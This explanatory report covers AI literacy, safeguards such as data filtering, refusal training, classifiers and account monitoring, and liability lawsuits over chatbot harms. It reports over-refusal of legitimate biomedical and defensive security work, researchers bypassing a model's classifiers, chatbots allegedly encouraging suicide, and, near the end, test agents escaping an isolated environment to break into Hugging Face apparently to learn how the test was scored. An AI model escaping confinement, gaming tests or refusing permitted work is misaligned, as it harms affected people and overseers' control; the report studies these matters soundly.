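AI literacy can also come with overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that nearly everyone who used ChatGPT in one study overestimated their performance, and that the more AI-literate users overestimated it more. The study did not test a course, so it doesn't show that teaching caused the overconfidence. But like the skid courses, it gives a reason to measure what people do after a lesson rather than how skilled they feel. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own abilities did not reliably predict how well they handled the chatbot.

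### Experts, citations and prompts to reflect

Even trained professionals follow wrong advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, compared physicians' diagnoses with and without ChatGPT. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice from the Saudi university KAUST for a talk on the research, attributes a gain of 27.5 percentage points to AI literacy training. But all 60 physicians had taken that training, which lasted at least 10 hours according to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*). The gain therefore shows the value of having ChatGPT, not of the training.

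A second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared trained physicians who got some wrong AI advice with others who got only correct advice. The wrong advice reduced accuracy by 14 points, according to KAUST. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced this effect.

Long experience seems to protect people only partly from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

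Telling users to check sources can fail because a source can seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. If the citations caused both changes, they improve accuracy only when the AI is right in more than about 57 percent of these disagreements between physician and AI.

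Designers can also build in prompts that make users think, such as asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments show that this may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. Showing people the evidence may not be enough to reduce overreliance. In a test with 26 participants, *PaperTrail* (2026) displayed the evidence for each claim in an AI answer about research papers. Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, but people relied on the answers about as much as before. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change in reliance.

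### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

The closest large test of user training against a digital hazard concerns phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent its staff simulated phishing emails about once a month for eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

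The hospital randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups. Anyone in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, the link led to either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and the lesson was either general or about the email the person had just fallen for. The table shows, for each of five of the ten emails, the share of recipients who clicked.

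| Subject of the email | No training | The four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, from about 13.8 percent. With so many employees, the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it gives an organization little protection. If an attacker sends a typical email to 20 untrained people who decide independently, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will click. With training, the chance is still about 92 percent.

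The effect was small partly because few people studied the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. In laboratory studies with better results, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material. The design also left out everyone who didn't click, although more than half of the staff clicked at least once during the trial.

People who finished an interactive lesson were later 19 percent less likely to click a phishing link than those who started one but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because people who finished a page of tips showed no such benefit. But finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, so the people who finished were probably more careful to begin with. Even if the lesson caused the whole 19 percent reduction, about 24 percent of staff would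 still fall for an email that would otherwise have fooled 30 percent.

The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

Ho and colleagues suggest spending limited money on technical measures instead. One is a physical security key that employees need in addition to a password, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Another is a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website. Both still protect an employee who has clicked a phishing link, though the employee can bypass the password manager by typing the password into the fake site.

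The hospital's security chief, Scott Currie, still sees a role for staff. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its defenses were 99.9 percent effective, about 15,000 malicious emails could get through. If all were as convincing as the test emails, untrained staff would click on about 2,070, and training would prevent about 255 of those clicks. Halving the number of malicious emails that get through would prevent about 1,035 clicks. Training could also lead staff to report attacks sooner, which the trial did not measure.

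Phishing differs from ordinary chatbot use because the victim is usually busy with something else and the attacker is trying to deceive them. The closest comparison is with spotting fakes and scams. But busy employees also click through workplace AI courses, as they do with phishing training, so these courses will probably achieve less than the AI lessons that paid volunteers completed in experiments.

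### Harms that education cannot reach

Safety education is meant for users who want to avoid harm. Someone who uses AI to write scams or break into computers intends harm, and better AI skills may make that person more dangerous. The provider can use its terms of use to justify closing the account afterwards, but only filters, refusals and other limits on the system can stop the harmful request.

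Other harms fall on people who aren't using the AI. A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of her can't protect herself by taking an AI course. The Digital Omnibus, which weakened the training duty in Article 4, also banned "nudifier" apps, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced. The ban covers other AI systems that can readily produce such images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this. Providers must take foreseeable misuse into account, as American mower makers had to after *Southland Mower*.

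Children and people in crisis may use chatbots but be unable to apply what they have learned. Young teenagers in the French workshop learned to question a chatbot, but two days later they still accepted about half of the poor prompts. Someone in despair may turn to a chatbot because it is kind and agreeable. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, none of the warnings reduced people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them. Some families have sued chatbot companies over harm to children and people in crisis.

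### What only the user knows

Some information is available only to the user. A chatbot asked for the maximum dose of a painkiller can't tell whether the user is a nurse, a worried parent or a novelist unless the user says so, and it can't easily check that claim. In the French study, prompts that left out key details tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Teaching people to supply context can therefore improve the chatbot's answers as well as people's judgment of those answers.

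Users also know how serious a mistake would be. A wrong date hardly matters in a pub quiz but could lose someone a court case. Checking every answer is unrealistic, since 40 answers a day at five minutes each would take more than three hours. Teaching people to recognize the few answers worth checking is more likely to change what they do than telling them never to trust AI.

Better design can reduce this burden. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask about a user's situation before giving an opinion. An agent can ask for confirmation before it deletes a folder, but the user may be the only person who knows that the folder contains the last copy of the family photographs.

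## Safeguards built into AI models and services, 2022 to 2026

Safeguards in an AI system can sometimes stop a person who means harm, which AI literacy lessons can't do. Model-level safeguards are limits that developers build into the AI model through its training data or training process. Service-level safeguards are filters, monitors and access rules that the provider runs around the model. The table lists six kinds of safeguard in the order developers apply them, with the closest level of the hierarchy of controls for each.

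| Safeguard | Where it sits | Closest level | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Model | Elimination | The model keeps related skills and can use information it finds later |
| Training the model to refuse | Model | Engineering control | The knowledge stays in the model, and refusals are not fully reliable |
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | Service | Engineering control, like an interlock | An interlock checks a physical condition, while a classifier estimates what a request is for |
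| Routing risky requests to a weaker model | Service | Substitution | A classifier has to notice the risk first |
| Account monitoring | Service | Administrative control | It may find misuse only after the harm |
| Restricted release | Service | Administrative control | For everyone without access, it works like elimination |

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can keep a language model from learning about a subject by removing text about it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and sent documents with two or more of them to a small AI system for review. A stricter version skipped the review and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 percent of the total.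 The two-step filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text learned little about the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on everything else. They also withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. But they could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, for instance in search results.

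Safeguards added later are easier to undo because they leave the knowledge in the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, so they could remove a few lines from a useful article and keep the rest. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in, trying to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing power.

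Filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for commercial developers. But the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has nearly 3 trillion.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version trained without this filtering scored 90.5 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering therefore reduced the gain over the previous model from about 57 points to about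 48, a cut of only about a sixth.

This is probably because hacking depends less on particular facts than making a biological weapon does. A filter can remove the steps for growing a certain virus, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted its model to keep that skill.

Independent tests suggest that the filtered model can still hack computer networks well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated networks, and it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model that the American company Anthropic gives only to approved organizations. Neither model completed the hardest network. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi is the first downloadable model to reach this level. Moonshot had said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with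 a downloadable model, and it did not do so, because stronger models already existed, although none of them could be downloaded.

### Training a model to refuse

After a model has learned from its training text, developers train it further to give helpful answers and decline dangerous requests. Refusal training was already in use when ChatGPT came out in 2022. It needs no separate filter, but anyone who gets past the refusal can reach the information stored in the model, and determined users have repeatedly done so.

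A model can have a high refusal rate and still be poor at judging which prompts to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. It measured judgment with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses 95 percent of both kinds scores 0, while one that refuses 85 percent of risky prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones scores 0.79.

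xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Three models failed to refuse even the prompts that the researchers had included as clear cases for refusal. Nine of the 18 models often gave a warning and then partly helped, which a count of refusals would not show.

The study can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because a service-level filter may have blocked a prompt before the model answered. Weidener and Brkić thought such filtering was likely for Anthropic's models, because nearly all of those models' refusals gave the same kind of reason.

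### Screening and rerouting requests

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic has published an unusual amount about its classifiers because it used them to release a model it had considered too dangerous. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the general public, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It gave access only to selected organizations that defend or maintain important software. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to the same kind of organizations, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra classifiers, went to everyone.

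When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, according to Anthropic, so the classifiers removed nearly all of Fable's advantage in hacking. Filtering removed a sixth of Kimi's gain, though the two companies used different tests. The engineering control seems to have worked better here than elimination, which ranks above it in the hierarchy, at least against users who don't try to get around the classifiers.

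Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a single technique that would defeat all the safeguards and found none, but AISI made progress toward one in a short initial test. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

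Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass was less serious than that response suggests, because weaker models on the market could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also reported that US government testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". A high block rate against one known technique is little evidence about unreported techniques, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant.

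Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. A second check can reduce false alarms. In Claude Opus 5, a newer model, a quick test of the model's internal activity screens every request and sends only the suspicious ones to a second check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

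At launch, Fable's biology classifier blocked nearly all requests about biology. The independent study *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) gave the model 1,122 problems in diagnosing rare diseases, and it refused 1,115. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. An average block rate below 5 percent of sessions can hide this. If 2 percent of sessions concern biology and the classifier blocks them all, most people will hardly notice, but a biologist can't use the model for work.

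The same study found that no weaker model took over in any of the 1,945 refusals recorded across all its tests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* probably explains why. Rerouting to a weaker model is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. For businesses and researchers who connect their software directly to the model, blocking is automatic, but they have to set up rerouting themselves.

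In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85 percent fewer biology requests now go to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

Anthropic also launched Fable with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with building advanced AI models. After complaints, the company made the safeguard visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). Users who aren't told that an answer is restricted may mistake it for the best the model can do. A notice lets them rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but it also lets attackers do the same.

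### Monitoring accounts and restricting release

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, each of which looks harmless. To find it, Anthropic keeps everything users send to its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. The rule covers business customers too. The company says it won't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. Customers still have to trust the provider with confidential material. Monitoring can also detect misuse too late, since closing an account doesn't undo help the user has already received.

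Restricted release uses information about the person, which a classifier mostly lacks. Anthropic now has verification programs for security professionals and life scientists, and it gives those it has verified more permissive safeguards. Employers similarly let only trained employees run a dangerous machine, but Anthropic's main concern is whether it can trust people's intentions.

Restriction also gives a company and its customers time, which can help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic used the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 to strengthen its classifiers, while the selected organizations looked for flaws in their own software. But restriction probably can't keep hacking ability from spreading for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out, which fits AISI's July estimate that downloadable models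 were four to seven months behind in hacking.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, the files that contain everything a model has learned, so people can download the model and run or change it on their own computers. Service-level safeguards don't come with the files, and users can remove refusal training. Of the six safeguards in the table, only data filtering is hard to undo, though it isn't permanent.

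The safeguards in these models can also be weak from the start. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks when AISI and its American counterpart tested the model in July 2026.

A developer also can't fix a problem in a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. Tesla could update its recalled cars remotely, but Moonshot can't update a copy of Kimi on someone else's computer. Old copies will last at least as long as old tractors, and nobody can order their owners to retrofit them.

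Downloadable models also have safety benefits. According to Baptista, Moonshot argues that they let more organizations check their own software, including neglected older systems. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an AI company. Filtering before release removed only part of Kimi's hacking ability, but it is still worth doing because it is one of the few safeguards that people can't easily strip out.

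### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A flesh-detecting saw relies on an electrical difference between skin and dry wood, but there is no such difference between a defender's request and an attacker's. Someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to write a better one. Biology has the same problem, known as dual use. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ that causes the disease. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

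Some people conclude that safety is not a property of a model at all, because the harm depends on who uses it and for what. This is a fair description of much security work, but it goes too far for extreme cases, since hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a complete plan to make a biological weapon.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 2,390 requests from a contest in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help strengthening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malware. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

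Telling the models that the work was authorized did not help. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent of the others. Students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something that sounded risky, so the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the claim, and the rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. The drop is limited evidence that the claim itself led to refusals, because rewording only the refused requests can't raise the rate, and a model may answer on a second try anyway. Still, it makes sense for a model to give such claims little weight, because attackers can make them too.

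*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping dangerous knowledge in a model but restricting access to it. Developers would mark the dangerous sentences in the training text and teach the model to use what it learned from them only when a request includes a special marker. The provider would never give that marker to the general public. One model could then serve both approved researchers and everyone else, but the provider would still have to decide whom to approve.

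Saws also differ from AI in who gets hurt when someone bypasses the safeguard. A carpenter cutting wet lumber can switch off flesh detection, mainly risking their own hand, while a chatbot user who could switch off the hacking filter would mostly endanger other people. AI companies therefore have a stronger reason than saw makers to stop users from bypassing safeguards, and less reason to trust those who say they need to.

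### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm on a SawStop costs the owner roughly $125 to $185. A false alarm on Fable is usually much less of a burden, because a weaker model answers a few seconds later. But Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including biology ones, to make attacking the filters more expensive.

Blocking legitimate work can do much more harm in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when the company's security team asked leading American models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to The Stack. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on their own computers to go through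 more than 17,000 log entries.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that relying on the restricted models during an attack is dangerous. He argued that attackers ignore such limits, so defenders need the same abilities without asking permission. This is a good argument for having an unrestricted model ready in advance, but a weaker one for removing safeguards from the strongest models, because attackers would get those too and Hugging Face managed with a less restricted model. A small company without the staff or hardware to run its own model would have had more trouble.

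A rough calculation shows when blocking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that blocking it would prevent, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Blocking does more good than harm if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. These examples use invented costs:

- If a false alarm costs $5 and blocking a real attack prevents $50 million in damage, the provider should block any request with more than about a one-in-10-million chance of being harmful.
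- If the false alarm delays the response to a break-in and costs $50,000, the threshold rises to about one in 1,000.
- If 99 percent of blocked attackers would get the same help from another model, blocking prevents only $500,000 on average, and the threshold for that $50,000 false alarm rises to about one in 11.

The first case explains why Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology at launch. It feared a catastrophe, and most false alarms only meant a somewhat worse answer. The third case explains why safeguards against ordinary hacking help are harder to justify once a downloadable model can give the same help. A wide safety margin makes most sense for abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere, and providers should narrow it as those abilities spread.

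Verifying defenders beforehand would reduce the harm from false alarms without helping attackers much. A company like Hugging Face can apply before it needs access, but a school district under attack for the first time probably won't have heard of the program.

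## Arguments and lawsuits over who is responsible for AI harm

When a chatbot or AI agent hurts someone, the user, the developer and sometimes the victim may each have had a chance to prevent it. Families and state governments have asked courts to decide who should have prevented the harm, mostly under rules made for older products and businesses. How well those rules work depends partly on how closely AI resembles older technology.

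### Comparisons with older technology

Engineers who study accidents usually look at the whole system around a machine, including its operators, their managers and the regulator, as Leveson and Turner did with the Therac-25. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology drew on Leveson's work to argue that AI should be studied the same way, because examining the software alone misses much of how AI can hurt people.

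*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the example of an app that can only label a photograph "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The app can't do much damage, however intelligent the model inside it, because the engineer has limited its outputs. Limiting chatbots and agents to two outputs would make them useless, because people want them for their ability to produce almost any text or command.

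Carmakers and saw makers can also test a product against a fixed standard, such as the 3.5 mm limit that the CPSC proposed for cuts from table saws. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that nobody can call an AI system safe without first defining what counts as unsafe. One commenter objected that a metal rod in a car is just as safe with or without a standard for such rods, but agreed that using a rod without one would be unwise. The standard matters because it gives people who can't test the rod themselves a reason to trust it.

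Lawyers for injured users compare chatbots with consumer products. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents one of the families suing OpenAI, wants product-liability law to make technology companies design their products to prevent foreseeable harm, according to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings similar suits. The reasoning is the same as Haddon's, that the company can change the design for everyone while each user can only be careful.

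Others think the comparison is misleading. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed AI policies fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. One of those realities is that AI, unlike a car in a crash test, can cause harm outside the laboratory while it is still being tested. Product rules mostly protect people from things that companies sell, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental models in a company test.

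### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that an AI model is not safe or unsafe in itself. Their main example is phishing. An email asking someone to open a file before a deadline is ordinary, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

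They concluded that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They also thought misuse was easier to detect from an account's history than from a single request.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included fake nude pictures of real people, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, since users would lose much less than if developers blocked all emails. This correction weakens the general claim. If a model-level safeguard can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context, its value depends on how much harm it prevents and how much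 legitimate use it blocks, which will differ from subject to subject.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) made a similar reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed that many safeguards belong elsewhere, but thought that intervening in the model sometimes makes sense and that blanket statements against either approach are unhelpful. Later evidence supports him on biology. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a model could be sure of not helping a bioterrorist only if it refused all bioengineering questions, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtering kept much of the dangerous biology out of their models and left the models' other abilities intact.

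The 2024 essay also reported that downloadable models added little to the cybersecurity risk from automatically finding software flaws. That finding is out of date now that anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The phishing example has held up better, because even a more capable model can't check an attachment it isn't given.

Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their view makes assigning responsibility "extremely messy". They thought developers should morally bear some of the cost of misuse but saw no legal way to make them. They also mentioned the principle of the least-cost avoider, which gives the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For example, if a monitor that stops a certain kind of attack would cost an AI developer $10 million a year, and the alternative is for 50,000 companies to spend $1,000 each on defenses, the developer can prevent the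 harm for a fifth of the cost. For phishing, the least-cost avoider may be the email provider, whose filter also stops messages that people write without AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. In November 2026, they gave more weight to how far AI could change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organizations to adapt more slowly. They want to reform institutions rather than leave everything to the technology or defend the status quo. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, someone still has to find ways to speed up drug testing.

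Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment, getting AI to do what people intend, as one of many defenses. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. Their focus on resilience follows from their expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. If attackers can download a model without safeguards, the remaining defenses have to be in hospitals, banks and email systems. Resilience also protects against attacks that don't involve AI. But it leaves potential victims paying for much of the protection, a problem the 2024 essay acknowledged.

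### What product-liability law requires

American product-liability law differs between states, but it generally covers two kinds of defect that matter for AI:

- A product has a design defect if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably dangerous.
- A maker is liable for failure to warn if it didn't tell users about a risk it knew of, or should have known of, and a reasonable warning would have prevented the injury.

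California's own test for defective design comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an operator with little training. A construction worker had jumped from a high-lift loader that seemed about to tip over on uneven ground. He blamed the lack of a roll bar and other safety features, while the defendants said the cause was his inexperience. The state's Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second part of the test, once the worker shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

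Makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, so a user who ignored the instructions may still win a claim but may receive less money. If a California jury sets damages at $10 million and finds the user 30 percent responsible, the user receives $7 million. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, the user would have received nothing.

Lawyers have long disagreed about when a warning can take the place of a safer design. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, wrote that a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and obey it. But its 1998 summary said that a maker must design out a risk if it reasonably can, and can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The law has moved toward the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safer design above warnings, and the Osorio verdict over a table saw without flesh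 detection fits this approach.

Evidence that chatbot warnings don't work weakens failure-to-warn claims but strengthens design claims. A family suing for failure to warn has to persuade a jury that a warning would have made a difference, and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with labels on a flattering chatbot suggests that it often wouldn't. In a design case, the same result undermines the argument that a label would have been enough.

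### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that product-liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Google and Character.AI's two founders also remained defendants, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia.

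Character.AI settled with the family through mediation, so no jury decided whether the design was defective (NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026)). By then other families had sued over teenagers who had died or harmed themselves (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

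Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, and families with unpaid claims have to share whatever money is left with other creditors. A buyer can often take over the product without taking on the company's old debts. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a weaker incentive for a startup that may not survive than for a company like Google.

In February 2026 a California court ordered that 12 suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT be coordinated in San Francisco. A motion describing eight of them listed the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against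 OpenAI* (2026)).

In October, Tech Justice Law filed more cases, which it expected to join the existing ones. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot, without prompting, led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. He had no history of mental illness, so a safeguard only for users with a known risk would not have covered him.

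Adam Raine was the 16-year-old in the first group of cases. In its November 2025 answer to his parents' suit, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

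The argument about terms is weak by itself, because a company with millions of teenage users can expect some to sign up without asking a parent, and some to be suicidal. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI's app was rated 12+ and 13+. Terms of use, like any other warning, also rely on users to obey them, and people in crisis are among the least able to do so.

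Causation is a stronger defense. According to the states' notice in the Character.AI bankruptcy, the service had more than 20 million monthly users. At the US suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 a year, a group that large would have about 2,800 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect. The real figure may be quite different, since many users are young or live abroad, but some deaths among them are certain. Families therefore need evidence from the conversations. If ChatGPT did urge Raine 100 times to get help, a jury will have to weigh that against everything else it told him.

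Terms of use are even less help when the victim never agreed to them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and two lawsuits claim that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. Adams's estate is suing in one of the coordinated cases. OpenAI failed to halt the other, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The strength of the claim that it could not have known depends on what the gunman typed, and that claim is harder to make for a company that monitors accounts for misuse.

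Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Their main claim is that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Such a claim generally avoids the problem of causation, because a state must show that a statement was misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The eight states also cite the danger of agents committing computer crimes or acting against their users' wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents.

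### Agents that act on their own

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, in an environment meant to be isolated. They got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers (Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test, while METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

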